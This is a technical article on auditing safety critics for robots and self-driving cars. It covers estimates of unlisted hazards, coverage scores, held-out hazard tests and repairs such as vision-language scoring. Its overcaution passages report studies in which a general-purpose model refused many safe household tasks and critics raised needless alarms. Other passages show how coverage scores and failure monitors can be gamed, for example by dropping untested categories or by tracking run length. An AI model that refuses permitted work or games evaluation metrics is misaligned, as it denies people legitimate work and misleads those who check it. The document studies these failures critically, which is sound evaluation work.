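Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an early study of 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects, so the researchers couldn't check the estimates. A later test used four documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. Two teams can therefore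 show that many hazards remain, but a low estimate from them is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

### Good–Turing and the next incident

Once a fleet is in use, the incident records provide another estimate. Suppose a developer has 400 incidents, sorted into kinds, and 18 of those kinds have occurred only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not seen before:

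chance of a new kind = kinds seen once ÷ incidents = 18 ÷ 400 = 4.5%

This works because any one of the 400 incidents can be taken out of the records and treated as the next one. It would look new only if it was the only incident of its kind, which is true of 18 of them.

The estimate is a probability, so it doesn't show how many kinds remain. A 4.5% chance could come from one unseen kind that accounts for 4.5% of incidents, or from 1,000 much rarer ones. It also doesn't show how serious a new kind would be.

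The result also depends on how finely the auditor sorts the incidents. If all collisions with fixed objects count as one kind, few kinds will have occurred only once. If chains, gates and bollards are separate kinds, and the auditor also separates day from night, 60 kinds might have occurred only once, and the estimate would rise to 15%. Neither estimate is wrong, because each uses a different definition of a kind. An auditor should treat incidents as different kinds if they would need different fixes, and keep the same definitions from one audit to the next.

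Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how strong this effect can be. They extended the Good–Turing idea from cases never seen to cases seen too rarely to learn from, and applied it to recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer categories, about 95% of the expected use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. Merging categories can only lower this figure, so a coarse list gives a minimum for the true gap.

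Good–Turing assumes that incidents are independent and that conditions stay the same. When seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on one day, they were probably repeating one mistake, so counting them as seven incidents makes the denominator too large and the estimate too low. A new city or a software update can also make old records a poor guide.

The developer can use the dates in the reference list to check earlier estimates against what happened next. Suppose that after the first 300 incidents, 15 kinds had occurred only once. The estimate would have been 5%, so the next 100 incidents should have included about five new kinds. If they included 15, either conditions or the way people sort incidents has probably changed.

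### Pairwise coverage

Capture–recapture and Good–Turing methods estimate how much is missing from a list, while coverage scores measure how much of the list a developer has tested. Suppose the developer describes each driving situation with five factors (weather, light, road type, nearby road user and the car's manoeuvre), each with four possible values. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, which may be too many to test thoroughly.

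Pairwise coverage counts only combinations of two values, such as "fog" with "cyclist". Five factors with four values each form ten pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160. If the tests include 112 of them, pairwise coverage is 112 ÷ 160 = 70%.

One test covers ten pairs because it sets all five factors. Sixteen well-chosen tests can cover all 160 pairs, but they include only 16 of the 1,024 full combinations and at most a quarter of the 640 combinations of three values. A fault that appears only with a cyclist, in fog, at night could easily go undetected even when pair coverage is 100%.

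A hazard that isn't in the categories has no effect on the score. Suppose the four road users are cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The developer scores 70% whether or not deer live beside the road. If an auditor makes the list more complete by adding deer as a fifth road user, the number of pairs rises to 176, and coverage from the same tests falls to 112 ÷ 176 = 64%.

A developer can also raise coverage by removing a category it has never tested. If it has tested nothing with a cyclist and removes cyclists from the list, the total falls to 144 pairs and coverage rises to 78%. An auditor should therefore ask for every version of the category list and compare scores only when the categories are the same.

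### WM-Cov and tests from a learned simulator

Learned simulators make coverage harder to measure because they don't always produce what the tester asks for. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep separate counts of the conditions the tester requested, those that appeared in the simulation, and those that appeared in a valid test. They made 360 requests to a system that generates camera images for two driving policies, including requests for rain at dusk, cyclists in fog and a lane closed for construction. The system completed 304 runs (84%) and only part of the other 56. In one group of 15 requests, the driving policy never responded, so counting those requests as tests would have been misleading.

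They also examined 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator. Of these, 690 were artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a broken road connection in the map. Another 230 were valid failures by the driving system, and 299 were valid high-risk situations. The next table shows the results of using different rules to choose 100 events from this set.

| Rule for choosing events | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
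|---|---|---|---|
| Widest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| *WM-Cov*'s combined rule | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing tests for coverage alone gave the highest score but the worst tests. The combined rule avoided artefacts partly because Cui and colleagues designed it to subtract points for them, so it depends on correct artefact labels. In a check of 141 events, the artefact labels were reliable, but the labellers often disagreed about which events were duplicates.

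*WM-Cov* removes false evidence from a coverage score but, like pairwise coverage, it misses anything outside its listed categories. For each factor, it divides the number of listed categories that appeared by the total number listed. If the learned simulator generated a new kind of danger that fitted none of these categories, the score would not change. An auditor using such a tool should keep a separate file of events that fit no category, since these may be the most useful results.

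*WM-Cov* also has a rule for when to stop testing. The tester stops when recent runs add little new coverage and no new kinds of valid failure, the failure rate is known precisely enough, and artefacts remain rare. The rule is sensible within one family of scenarios, though new findings can also level off because the simulator has already produced everything it can.

### Comparing simulated traffic with real traffic

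Comparing a simulator with recordings of real streets can reveal gaps that scoring the simulator alone would miss. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) turn each traffic scene into a graph, with points for road users and lines showing who is following, beside or facing whom. They defined 18 common patterns by hand and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from the Argoverse dataset and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The patterns covered 62% of the points overall, so many road users were in arrangements that the 18 patterns did not include.

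In a "cut-out" at a junction, a vehicle moves out of its lane and exposes whatever was ahead of it. This pattern appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. Oncoming traffic at a junction appeared in 9.1% of the real scenes and 2.6% of the simulated ones. A car simply following another was more common in the simulation (42.3%) than in the real scenes (31.8%). Mühlenstädt and Bause generated the CARLA traffic with their own script on six maps, so the differences apply to that script and not to everything CARLA can do. An auditor can use the comparison to list unsampled situations for the developer to add.

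Simulated scenes can also match real ones in pattern but differ in detail. In scenes with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, CARLA had too few cases in which the neighbouring vehicle was travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. It also underrepresented combinations of manoeuvres, such as following and overtaking, which occurred together in 15.2% of real scenes but only 1.8% of simulated ones.

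Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that one can look for gaps without defining patterns first. But the network's input describes every road user as a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle. A deer would be missing or in the wrong category, and a wheelchair user would probably count as a pedestrian. The method therefore still depends on a list of road users that somebody chose when the dataset was made.

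Even for listed situations, passing a test may mean less than the score suggests. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that coverage scores assume consistent behaviour. A car that completes a turn safely should also complete it when the test starts halfway through. Most of the eight openly available driving systems they tested weren't consistent in this way. One pass in the "fog with cyclist" category is therefore weak evidence about other situations in that category, so an auditor should ask how many different tests each category contains.

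Whoever decides on release judges how much coverage is enough, but the auditor can make the coverage score more informative by checking the categories against the reference list. If 30 of 400 recorded incidents fit no category, the auditor should report that 7.5% alongside the score. A real hazard with no category raises this percentage but doesn't lower the score.

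## Testing the critic on hazards it was never trained on

An auditor can imitate a hazard that nobody has thought of by leaving a known hazard out of the critic's training and presenting it afterwards. This helps predict how the critic will react to a missing hazard, which isn't possible from even an accurate estimate of how many hazards are missing.

### The test step by step

1. Choose one kind of hazard and remove it from training.
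2. Retrain the critic with everything else unchanged.
3. Fix the alarm threshold, using only trained hazards and safe scenes.
4. Measure how often the critic catches the held-out hazard, and how often it raises an alarm in a matched safe scene.
5. Put the hazard back and repeat the test with the next kind.
6. Run the same scenes on a critic trained on the full list.

The held-out kind of hazard has to be broad. If the auditor of the delivery robot holds out cellar hatches but leaves trenches and steps in training, the critic may catch the hatches because it has learned about other holes. That result is little evidence of how it would handle a hazard with nothing similar on the list. Holding out every kind of drop is a harder and more informative test. The auditor should decide what the held-out kind includes before seeing any results, and name the most similar hazard that stayed in training.

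An auditor can remove drops from training in two ways. The first is to take every hole out of the simulator, which imitates an absent hazard and leaves the critic with no training target for holes. The second is to keep the holes but delete the penalty for falling in, which imitates an unpenalized hazard and teaches the critic that falling in is harmless. A critic will probably do worse after the second, so the auditor should report which one they used.

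Held-out hazards must not influence any choice before the final test, including how long to train and which saved version of the critic to keep. If the developer lowers the threshold until the critic detects the drops, the drops are no longer held out.

An alarm counts as catching a hazard only if the robot still has time to stop. This matters for critics that look ahead by generating video, such as *WAtcher* (2026), a safety system for robot arms. On real data, the frames it generates blur after about 0.3 seconds. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 45 centimetres in that time.

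### Safe twins

A critic can catch every hazard by raising an alarm all the time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends reporting safety together with task performance, so that a high rejection rate isn't enough to make an overcautious model look good. The auditor also needs a safe version of each hazardous scene that differs only in the detail that makes the scene dangerous. For a street with an open hatch, the safe version is the same street with the hatch shut.

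In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) built scenes for robots in sets of three. In one example, a robot has to clear a desk. In the safe scene, it can remove an object without harm. In the hazardous scene, a heavy item rests on that object and falls when the robot removes the object. In the third, the heavy item stands beside the object, an arrangement that looks just as unusual but is harmless. A guard that reacts to any odd arrangement would raise an alarm in the third scene as well as the second.

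They checked each set in a physics simulator. The hazardous scene had to stay stable for 30 seconds with the robot still, and the robot's action then had to cause the harm. The same action had to be harmless in the other two scenes. An auditor can use the same checks to avoid marking a critic wrong when it correctly gives no warning about a supposed hazard that never causes harm in the test.

The twins should also match in length. Failed runs often last until a time limit, so a monitor can score well just by measuring how long a run has lasted. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early-warning systems for robots, cites a case in which a simple counter that tracked the stages of a run got a perfect score.

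A second kind of twin keeps the scene the same and changes the action. The critic should flag driving across the open hatch but not stopping in front of it. Bolla's critics recognised dangerous situations much better than they ranked actions within one, and a test that varies only the scene would not reveal that weakness.

Some systems can also refer a decision to a person. The safety gate in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) does this when it identifies a hazard that its template library doesn't cover. If the auditor counts a referral in the hazardous scene as a catch, they also have to count a referral in the safe twin as a false alarm.

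### A worked result

Suppose the auditor holds out drops and tests the delivery robot's critic on 300 scenes of each type. The numbers are invented.

| Test scenes | Critic trained without drops | Critic trained on the full list |
|---|---|---|
| Trained hazards, such as hitting a person | 285 caught (95%) | 285 caught (95%) |
| Drops | 120 caught (40%) | 279 caught (93%) |
| Safe twins of the drops | 15 false alarms (5%) | 15 false alarms (5%) |

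The critic caught 40% of the 300 drops and missed the other 180. The margin of error on the 40%, at 95% confidence, is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 300) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points either way. A critic that raised alarms at random in 5% of scenes would catch 5% of the drops, so this critic has learned something that carries over to them, perhaps from kerbs.

The sixth step helps the auditor find out why the critic misses drops. In the last column, the critic trained on the full list catches 93% of them, so the sensors can detect them and the network can learn to recognize them. The fall to 40% therefore comes from leaving drops out of training. If the full-list critic had caught only 45%, the auditor would look for a problem with the sensors or the network instead.

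Results on the twins can change the conclusion about a critic. If the first critic had raised an alarm at 114 of the 300 shut hatches (38%), its 40% catch rate for open hatches would show only that it reacts to hatches, open or shut.

### What a perfect score allows

Now suppose a critic catches all 300 held-out drops. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent trials is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

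m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994, or about 1%

A fleet that met 2,000 open hatches a year could therefore miss about 20 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor made the 300 scenes by filming 15 hatches from 20 angles each, and the critic always gives the same answer for the same hatch, there are only 15 independent trials and the limit is 18%.

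These trials all test the same kind of hazard, so to learn about new kinds, the auditor has to count kinds rather than trials. Suppose the auditor holds out eight kinds in turn, and the critic passes all eight tests. Even if those eight were a random sample, the same calculation would allow the critic to fail on up to 31% of all kinds. They aren't a random sample, because each is a hazard that somebody thought of, and the ones nobody thought of may be stranger. The auditor should report the result for every kind and highlight the worst.

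### When retraining costs too much

Holding out eight kinds of hazard, one at a time, means training eight critics in addition to the one trained on the full list. Because training runs vary by chance, each critic should be trained about three times, which makes 27 runs. If one run takes nine days on a graphics processor, the total is 243 processor-days. An outside auditor may also lack the developer's training code.

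The method that requires less work leaves the critic unchanged and inserts new hazards into the test scenes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a test of this kind for driving models that explain their decisions in words. For each of 66 road scenes, the researchers painted one hazard into the forward camera image, such as a fire, a vehicle going the wrong way, or a fallen cyclist. They used the model's response to the original image as the baseline.

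This method has the advantage of testing the critic that the developer will release, whereas retraining produces a slightly different critic each time. But nobody has removed the hazard from training, so a critic that scores high may already have been trained on it. The auditor can search the training logs, but a critic built on a general-purpose model may have learned about fires from pictures on the internet. The auditor also has no second critic trained on the inserted hazard to compare against, and so can't tell whether a low score is due to the training or the sensors.

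Editing a hazard into an image may leave marks, such as a blurred edge, and a critic could react to those instead of the hazard. The untouched original doesn't control for this, so a better comparison image has something harmless added in the same place by the same method, such as a parked bicycle where the fallen cyclist would be. A single edited camera image also lacks the movement and lidar data that some critics rely on.

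### New kinds or new scenery

Much of the generalisation that researchers report comes from tests that change the rooms, objects or tasks but keep the same kinds of hazard. SafeVLA's tests with changed lighting and materials are an example. The guard that Liu and colleagues trained reduced hazardous outcomes by an average of 76.3 percentage points across five robot policies in simulation. It still worked on scene templates held out of training, but those templates belonged to the same seven hazard categories as the training scenes. In a further test on separately generated scenes, the guard reduced hazards for every policy, but the robots also completed fewer of the safe tasks.

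Monitors can lose accuracy even when only the task is new. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares systems that predict robot task failures. One, which flags unusual inputs, fell from 67.0% balanced accuracy on familiar tasks to 51.3% on new ones, barely better than guessing. Another fell from 99.2% to 79.7% on a real robot arm. In *ReAP* (2026), the best monitor reached 67.7% on new tasks. These systems detect task failures, which may be harmless, but a critic that is less accurate on new tasks is unlikely to do better when the hazard is also new.

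The phrase "out of distribution" can refer to different kinds of test, so an auditor has to find out what changed between training and testing. *SafeLoop* (2026) uses it for tasks that the robot's policy had not trained on, with new layouts and new patterns of contact.

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of actions that a robot could take at the same moment, one safe and one unsafe, to train a model to plan household chores. It then changed the test tasks by adding an object to the scene or replacing the object the robot had to handle. The model met 20 of 50 safety conditions (40%) on tasks like those in training and 337 of 630 (53%) on the changed tasks.

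Both tests used the same seven types of risk, so the hazards were new only in appearance. The higher score on the changed tasks doesn't show that novelty helps, because the 40%, based on 50 conditions, could be off by about 14 points either way. On the changed tasks, the model met 29 of 37 conditions about falling objects but none of the 12 about water spills, a large difference that can't be seen in the total.

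One of the added objects was a carving knife, which could have introduced a new kind of hazard. But Lee and colleagues kept each task's original safety conditions, none of which concerned sharp objects. A robot would therefore have lost no points for mishandling the knife, even though doing so is hazardous.

The raw counts also don't match the headline figures. For the same model, Lee and colleagues report safety recall of 58.9% on one set of changed tasks and 79.5% on the other. Pooling the sets can't give 53%, so the two tables must count conditions differently. An auditor should ask for the counts behind any percentage.

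A second experiment accidentally came closer to a held-out test. Lee and colleagues applied their method to another collection of household tasks with five kinds of hazard, but the method produced no training pairs for two of those kinds. The table shows how often the model chose the correct safe action.

| Kind of hazard | Training pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 123 | 3.4% | 42.8% |
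| Appliance misuse | 100 | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| Unsanitary conditions | 144 | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Food spoilage | 0 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Falling or tripping | 0 | 0.0% | 7.8% |

One would expect this pattern if training on some hazards did little for others. However, the two kinds had no pairs because the model failed to produce the right action even when a hint named the hazard, so they may be harder. A model trained on all five kinds would have shown which explanation is right. The experiment also used a single training run and tested a planner, which chooses actions, rather than a critic, which judges them.

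*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* pairs each preventable hazard with a safe variant. For example, a robot moves either a cup of coffee or a solid cube next to a laptop. The study also includes tasks the robot should refuse outright, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave.

The researchers gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, five combinations of information and tools. All five versions refused all 96 dangerous tasks. But the version that received only the written task also refused 42 of 90 safe variants, and adding a written description of the scene raised this to 58. The model refused none of the safe variants when it had a camera image and a structured set of safety functions to choose from.

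Even the best result, 96 out of 96 with no false refusals, could come from a model that refused anything involving a microwave, a toaster or soap, because the safe variants match only the preventable hazards, not the tasks that should be refused. Including a safe task, such as heating a china cup in the microwave, would have helped test for this.

The model was not trained specifically on these hazards, but they were not withheld from it either, and metal in microwaves is a familiar warning. The study therefore tests general knowledge on a few hand-picked scenes and does not include the new kinds of hazard that an auditor needs. In a separate comparison, the newer GPT-6 missed 3.8% of hazards with the structured functions, compared with 7.5% for GPT-4o.

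*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores robot policies against 13 safety categories. The list is broader than one based on collisions, but only five of the categories are physical hazards with their own costs: excessive force, heat, crossing a boundary, two arms coming too close together, and doing steps in the wrong order. The other eight are changes to the instruction or the camera image, such as an ambiguous command or poor lighting.

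The test used 66 scenarios built from objects already in the simulator, and each policy ran 50 times per setting. Of the four policies with full scores, the best completed 42% of runs safely and the worst 20%. Heat was the hardest hazard for both: the best completed 35% of those runs safely and the worst 12%. Steps in the wrong order were the easiest, at 47% and 27%.

Lyu and colleagues did not remove any hazards from training. Hot surfaces may have been a new kind of hazard for some of the policies, but the scores don't show whether they were, and they combine the difficulty of the hazard with the difficulty of the task. The scenarios reuse existing objects, so the test leaves out anything the simulator lacks. Lyu and colleagues leave human–robot interaction for future work.

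Their scoring would still work for testing a safety filter. It sorts runs into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. An auditor could run a policy with and without the filter and check whether the unsafe runs become safe successes. If they mostly become safe failures, the filter is preventing harm by keeping the policy from completing its task.

None of these studies removed a whole kind of hazard from the training list, retrained a critic and compared it with one trained on the full list. A developer who cites them as evidence that a critic will handle unlisted hazards is claiming more than the studies tested. *WAtcher* reports that its hazard labels come from written rules, its transfer to new tasks is partial, and most of its rejections are false alarms. It also warns that because its policy and safety check share one video model, the policy may propose a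 hazardous action and the check may accept it if that model can't predict the hazard.

### How simulator realism limits the test

A held-out hazard in a simulator is still simulated, so the critic may catch a hatch with a clean rectangular edge and miss a real one with a rusty lip and a shadow across it. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write that such differences can cause false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, or false alarms, where it fails in simulation but passes in reality. They point out that false confidence can leave real failures undiscovered, while false alarms waste engineers' time.

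One review covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 94% report some validation or measurement, but only 34 studies measure safety outcomes such as collisions. Many compare images or sensor readings instead. A simulated image can look more realistic without changing what the car does, and a small timing error can change whether it brakes soon enough. An auditor told that a simulator is "validated" should therefore ask what the developer compared.

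Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that running more simulations reduces the uncertainty due to chance but leaves systematic errors in place, and that tests sharing a modelling error aren't independent evidence. If the simulator draws the inside of every hatch too dark, all 300 trials share that error. The 1% limit then applies only to simulated hatches, and the miss rate for real ones could be much higher.

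They call for paired tests, which run the same scene in simulation and in reality. Suppose the auditor stages 60 drops on a test track, using pits too shallow to damage the robot, and recreates each one in the simulator. The results are again invented.

| | Caught on the track | Missed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in simulation | 47 | 10 |
| Missed in simulation | 1 | 2 |

The critic catches 57 of 60 drops in simulation (95%) but 48 on the track (80%). The 10 drops in the upper right, which it caught in simulation but missed on the track, are the false confidence. They are 18% of the drops it caught in simulation, though with so few trials the true share could be from about 10% to 29%. The safe twins need the same comparison, because the critic may also raise more alarms on real paving than on simulated paving.

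With a learned simulator, the auditor also has to check that the video shows the harm, because Lai and colleagues found that video models often leave it out. If the harm is missing, a critic that gives no warning has predicted the video correctly, so the auditor has to discard the trial or stage it another way. For hazards too dangerous to stage with people, such as a child reaching for a kettle, the auditor can use a dummy and cold water. This tests whether the critic recognises the scene, though the dummy won't move like a child.

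## Ways to widen what the critic treats as dangerous

When an audit finds a missing hazard, the simplest repair is to add it to the simulator and define a penalty for it. This works only for hazards somebody has thought of, such as a cellar hatch. Researchers have also tried broader repairs, in which the critic learns from people's labels, a model's judgements, generated scenes or signs that a situation is unfamiliar. Each repair changes who decides what counts as a hazard, and most also cause false alarms, leave work unfinished or take up people's time. The developer should repeat the held-out tests after any of these repairs.

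### Labelling failures on images

People can often recognise a failure in a picture even when they couldn't write a rule for it. Nakamura and colleagues relied on this when they trained a safety filter to stop a robot arm from spilling Skittles out of an open bag. A written rule would have needed the position of every sweet, and the cameras can't see inside the bag. They recorded 1,300 runs on the real arm, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 lifted the bag safely and 150 spilled the sweets. They labelled the failures by hand for the classifier that supplies the critic's margin, and trained a simulator on the same runs.

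They tested the filter on a policy deliberately trained to lift the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills were a single sweet. With so few runs, this policy's true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. A better policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't seem to interfere with careful handling.

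The same filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the new bags but the learned simulator mispredicted how they would move, in which case more labels would not have helped.

With this repair, the people who label the images decide what a failure is, but they can only label what somebody has recorded. The researchers made the 150 spills themselves. To add broken glass to the list, a developer would have to record breakages, label them and retrain the critic. An auditor should also check where the labels came from. In the same researchers' simulated block-lifting task, the labels came from a rule about the angle of the blocks, so the classifier learned a written rule from pictures.

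### Feedback on whole runs

Labelling every image takes a lot of work. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, reduced it by asking an evaluator for one verdict on a longer stretch of behaviour, up to a whole run. The evaluator marks a stretch as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. The method copies that verdict to every moment in the stretch and then estimates how safe each moment is:

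chance that a moment is safe = appearances in safe stretches ÷ all appearances

A moment gets a penalty if its score is below 0.5. Suppose a delivery robot passes a bakery in 50 recorded runs, and in 30 of them it later falls into a hatch further down the street. Only the other 20 runs count in the bakery's favor, so it scores 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4, and the robot learns to avoid the bakery although nothing dangerous happens there. Judging shorter stretches of each run would separate the bakery from the hatch, but it would require more verdicts.

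Chirra and colleagues prove that, with correct feedback on every situation, the method's only mistake is giving a cost to some safe moments. An unsafe moment never appears in a safe stretch, so it always gets a cost.

The extra caution lowered the reward in a task where a simulated car had to drive in a circle without crossing a boundary. Policies trained on whole-run verdicts earned an average reward of 9.37, compared with 14.34 for the best policy trained on the true cost. Both broke the rule less than 1% of the time. Comparing an average with a best run exaggerates the gap, but loosening the cost limit did recover some of the lost reward. However, a developer has to guess how far to loosen it.

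The evaluator in these experiments was a script that read the simulator's true cost, so the results show how well the method can recover an existing hazard list. Nobody used the method to add a hazard. In the driving tasks and the tasks with small obstacles, the evaluator also had to judge every step. An untrained car drove so badly that almost any longer stretch would have been unsafe, and labeling it as such would not have shown which moments made it unsafe.

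To save more work, Chirra and colleagues showed the evaluator only runs that contained enough new situations. This worked better than the other ways they tried of choosing runs. But if an open hatch looks the same to the robot as a shut one, a run that ends in the hatch might not count as new, and the evaluator might never see it.

### Scores from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, can replace most of the human labelling. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, used one to train robot policies in five steps:

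1. Record runs in the simulator and mark each whole run as safe or unsafe.
2. Have the model score every image from 0 to 1 on several set questions, which together form a rubric.
3. Multiply each score by a weight chosen by hand, and add up the results.
4. Fit a curve that turns the total into a safety margin, using the safe and unsafe marks.
5. Train a reachability critic on the margin. Where the critic rates a situation as safe, the policy trains only on its task. Elsewhere it trains only to get back to safety.

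The finished robot runs without the critic or the vision-language model, so this repair changes the policy and leaves no filter behind.

The five questions for a small wheeled robot are how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is heading towards it (4), whether they are touching (5), whether part of it is hidden (2) and how much room is left to get round it (3). A picture of an open hatch in an empty street would score close to 0 on all five, because the questions cover obstacles but not holes.

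Tayal and Nambi report that their method reduced the cost of safety violations by 57% on average compared with *SafeVLA*. The table gives their results for each of the five simulated tasks. A run counts as a safe success if the robot finishes the task without a violation.

| Task | *SafeVLA* cost | *ShieldVLA* cost | Fall in cost | Safe successes, *SafeVLA* | Safe successes, *ShieldVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
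| Steering a simple car past obstacles | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% | 22% | 32% |
| Driving a small wheeled robot to a target | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| Finding a place in a house | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% | 59% | 68% |
| Fetching an object in a house | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% | 34% | 49% |
| Reaching past a cylinder with an arm | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% | 34% | 45% |

The five reductions average 47%, and the total cost falls by 55%, so neither calculation gives exactly 57%. The improvement is large on most tasks. It is least certain for finding a place in a house, where the reduction of 0.38 is less than twice the standard deviation between training runs (0.23).

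The rubric did not always make the robots more cautious. Tayal and Nambi trained the same critic on a plain collision signal. With that signal, the wheeled robot's cost was only 2.80, but it succeeded safely in 31% of runs, compared with 54% with the rubric. The arm showed the same pattern. In the fetching task, the plain signal gave more safe successes, 60% against 49%, but its cost was also higher. A developer who chooses the rubric may therefore accept more violations in exchange for more completed tasks.

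The model's scores were least useful on rare, difficult images. The researchers picked 160 scenes from the wheeled robot's task, with extra weight on the most dangerous ones, and measured how well the scores separated safe from unsafe just before contact. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a small model scored 0.500 because it gave the same answer to every question about an image. A larger model scored 0.512. Adding two questions suggested by a third, much larger model raised the score to 0.608, which is still a weak signal for the moments when a critic matters most.

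Both new questions were about obstacles, as were the two that the same procedure produced for the household robot. This isn't surprising, because the procedure starts from pairs of images where the one from a safe run received the worse score, and produces a question meant to put them in the right order. If no mark records a kind of harm, a run that contains it counts as safe, and nothing prompts a question about it.

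What counts as a hazard now depends on the people who write the questions and set the weights, the vision-language model, and whoever wrote the simulator's test for an unsafe run. The questions for the household tasks follow *SafeVLA*'s five hazards, but some are worded more broadly than the original code. One question asks about contact with hot surfaces, so it could flag a robot arm resting on a stovetop, which the original check does not.

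Whether it would do so depends on which images the model receives. The household prompt says that the simulator has already detected a collision or violation, but the paper describes scoring every image. If the developer sends only images with a detected violation, the model never receives the stovetop image. If the developer sends every image, the prompt is false for most safe images and may raise their scores. An auditor should ask which images the developer sent.

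### Generated scenes

Labels and scores are no help if the hazard never appears, but a learned simulator can generate it. In February 2026, Waymo published examples from its world model that include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a drive out of a raging fire, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex and a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data.

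This gives the choice of hazards to the engineers who write the prompts, and they won't ask for a hazard they haven't thought of, such as an open hatch. The videos used to train the underlying model, Genie 3, also shape how a generated elephant or flood looks and behaves. If most of the elephants in those videos walk calmly, the generated ones may seldom charge.

A generated hazard also needs a safety cost, which is a score for how dangerous it is. In *SafeDojo (2026)*, a method for training robot arms inside generated video, one network produces the video, a second judges from the images whether the arm is completing its task, and a third sets the safety cost by predicting the chance that the arm will touch an obstacle. For each group of four tasks, the third network learned from 750 recordings with collisions and 750 without. On the kind of obstacle layout used in training, this method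 raised the share of safe successes by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative. But the safety cost could stay close to 0 if the video showed the arm tipping hot coffee over somebody without touching an obstacle.

Waymo doesn't explain in its post how it scores a generated scene. The post's example of a flooded street appeared about two months before the recall incident, in which a Waymo car drove into deep water. The incident shows that a developer can have floods in its simulator and still release a car that drives into one. It doesn't show that training on flood scenes fails, because Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its cars trained on them or what penalty applied.

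Waymo also gives no figures for false alarms, but generated scenes could make a critic miss hazards or block safe actions. A critic may learn that a risky action is safe if the video leaves out the harm, as many videos did in the tests by Lai and colleagues. If the sensors can't reveal a hazard, generating it too often can make the filter block safe actions, as with the hatch that the robot's camera can't see.

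### Assuming the worst about what the designer left out

A machine can also avoid situations its designers never prepared it for, even if nobody has named the danger. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of this idea. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the paper proposes that a robot should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, and be unsure what the designer wants in others.

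*Inverse Reward Design* describes a test in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer rewards the robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt to grass, but forgets that lava might exist. There is no lava in training, so any reward value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't tell from the reward whether lava is good, bad or harmless.

Suppose a robot considers three equally likely values for a square of lava: −10, 0 and +10. The short route to the target earns 5 points plus the value of the one lava square it crosses, so its total could be −5, 5 or 15. A detour around the lava earns 3. A robot that plans for the average would cross the lava, because the short route averages 5. A robot that compares the worst cases, −5 and 3, takes the detour.

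In the experiments, robots that planned for the worst case entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The worst-case planners did less well when a classifier first sorted each square into the terrain types the designer knew about, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expected that robots would eventually have to ask their designers about such cases.

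### UNISafe: treating the unfamiliar as a failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* applies a similar idea to robots with cameras. Its filter, UNISafe, addresses a fault in learned simulators. When the researchers had one simulate a car driving into an area missing from the training data, the simulated car jumped to a safe place. A critic trained on that prediction would learn to treat the area as harmless.

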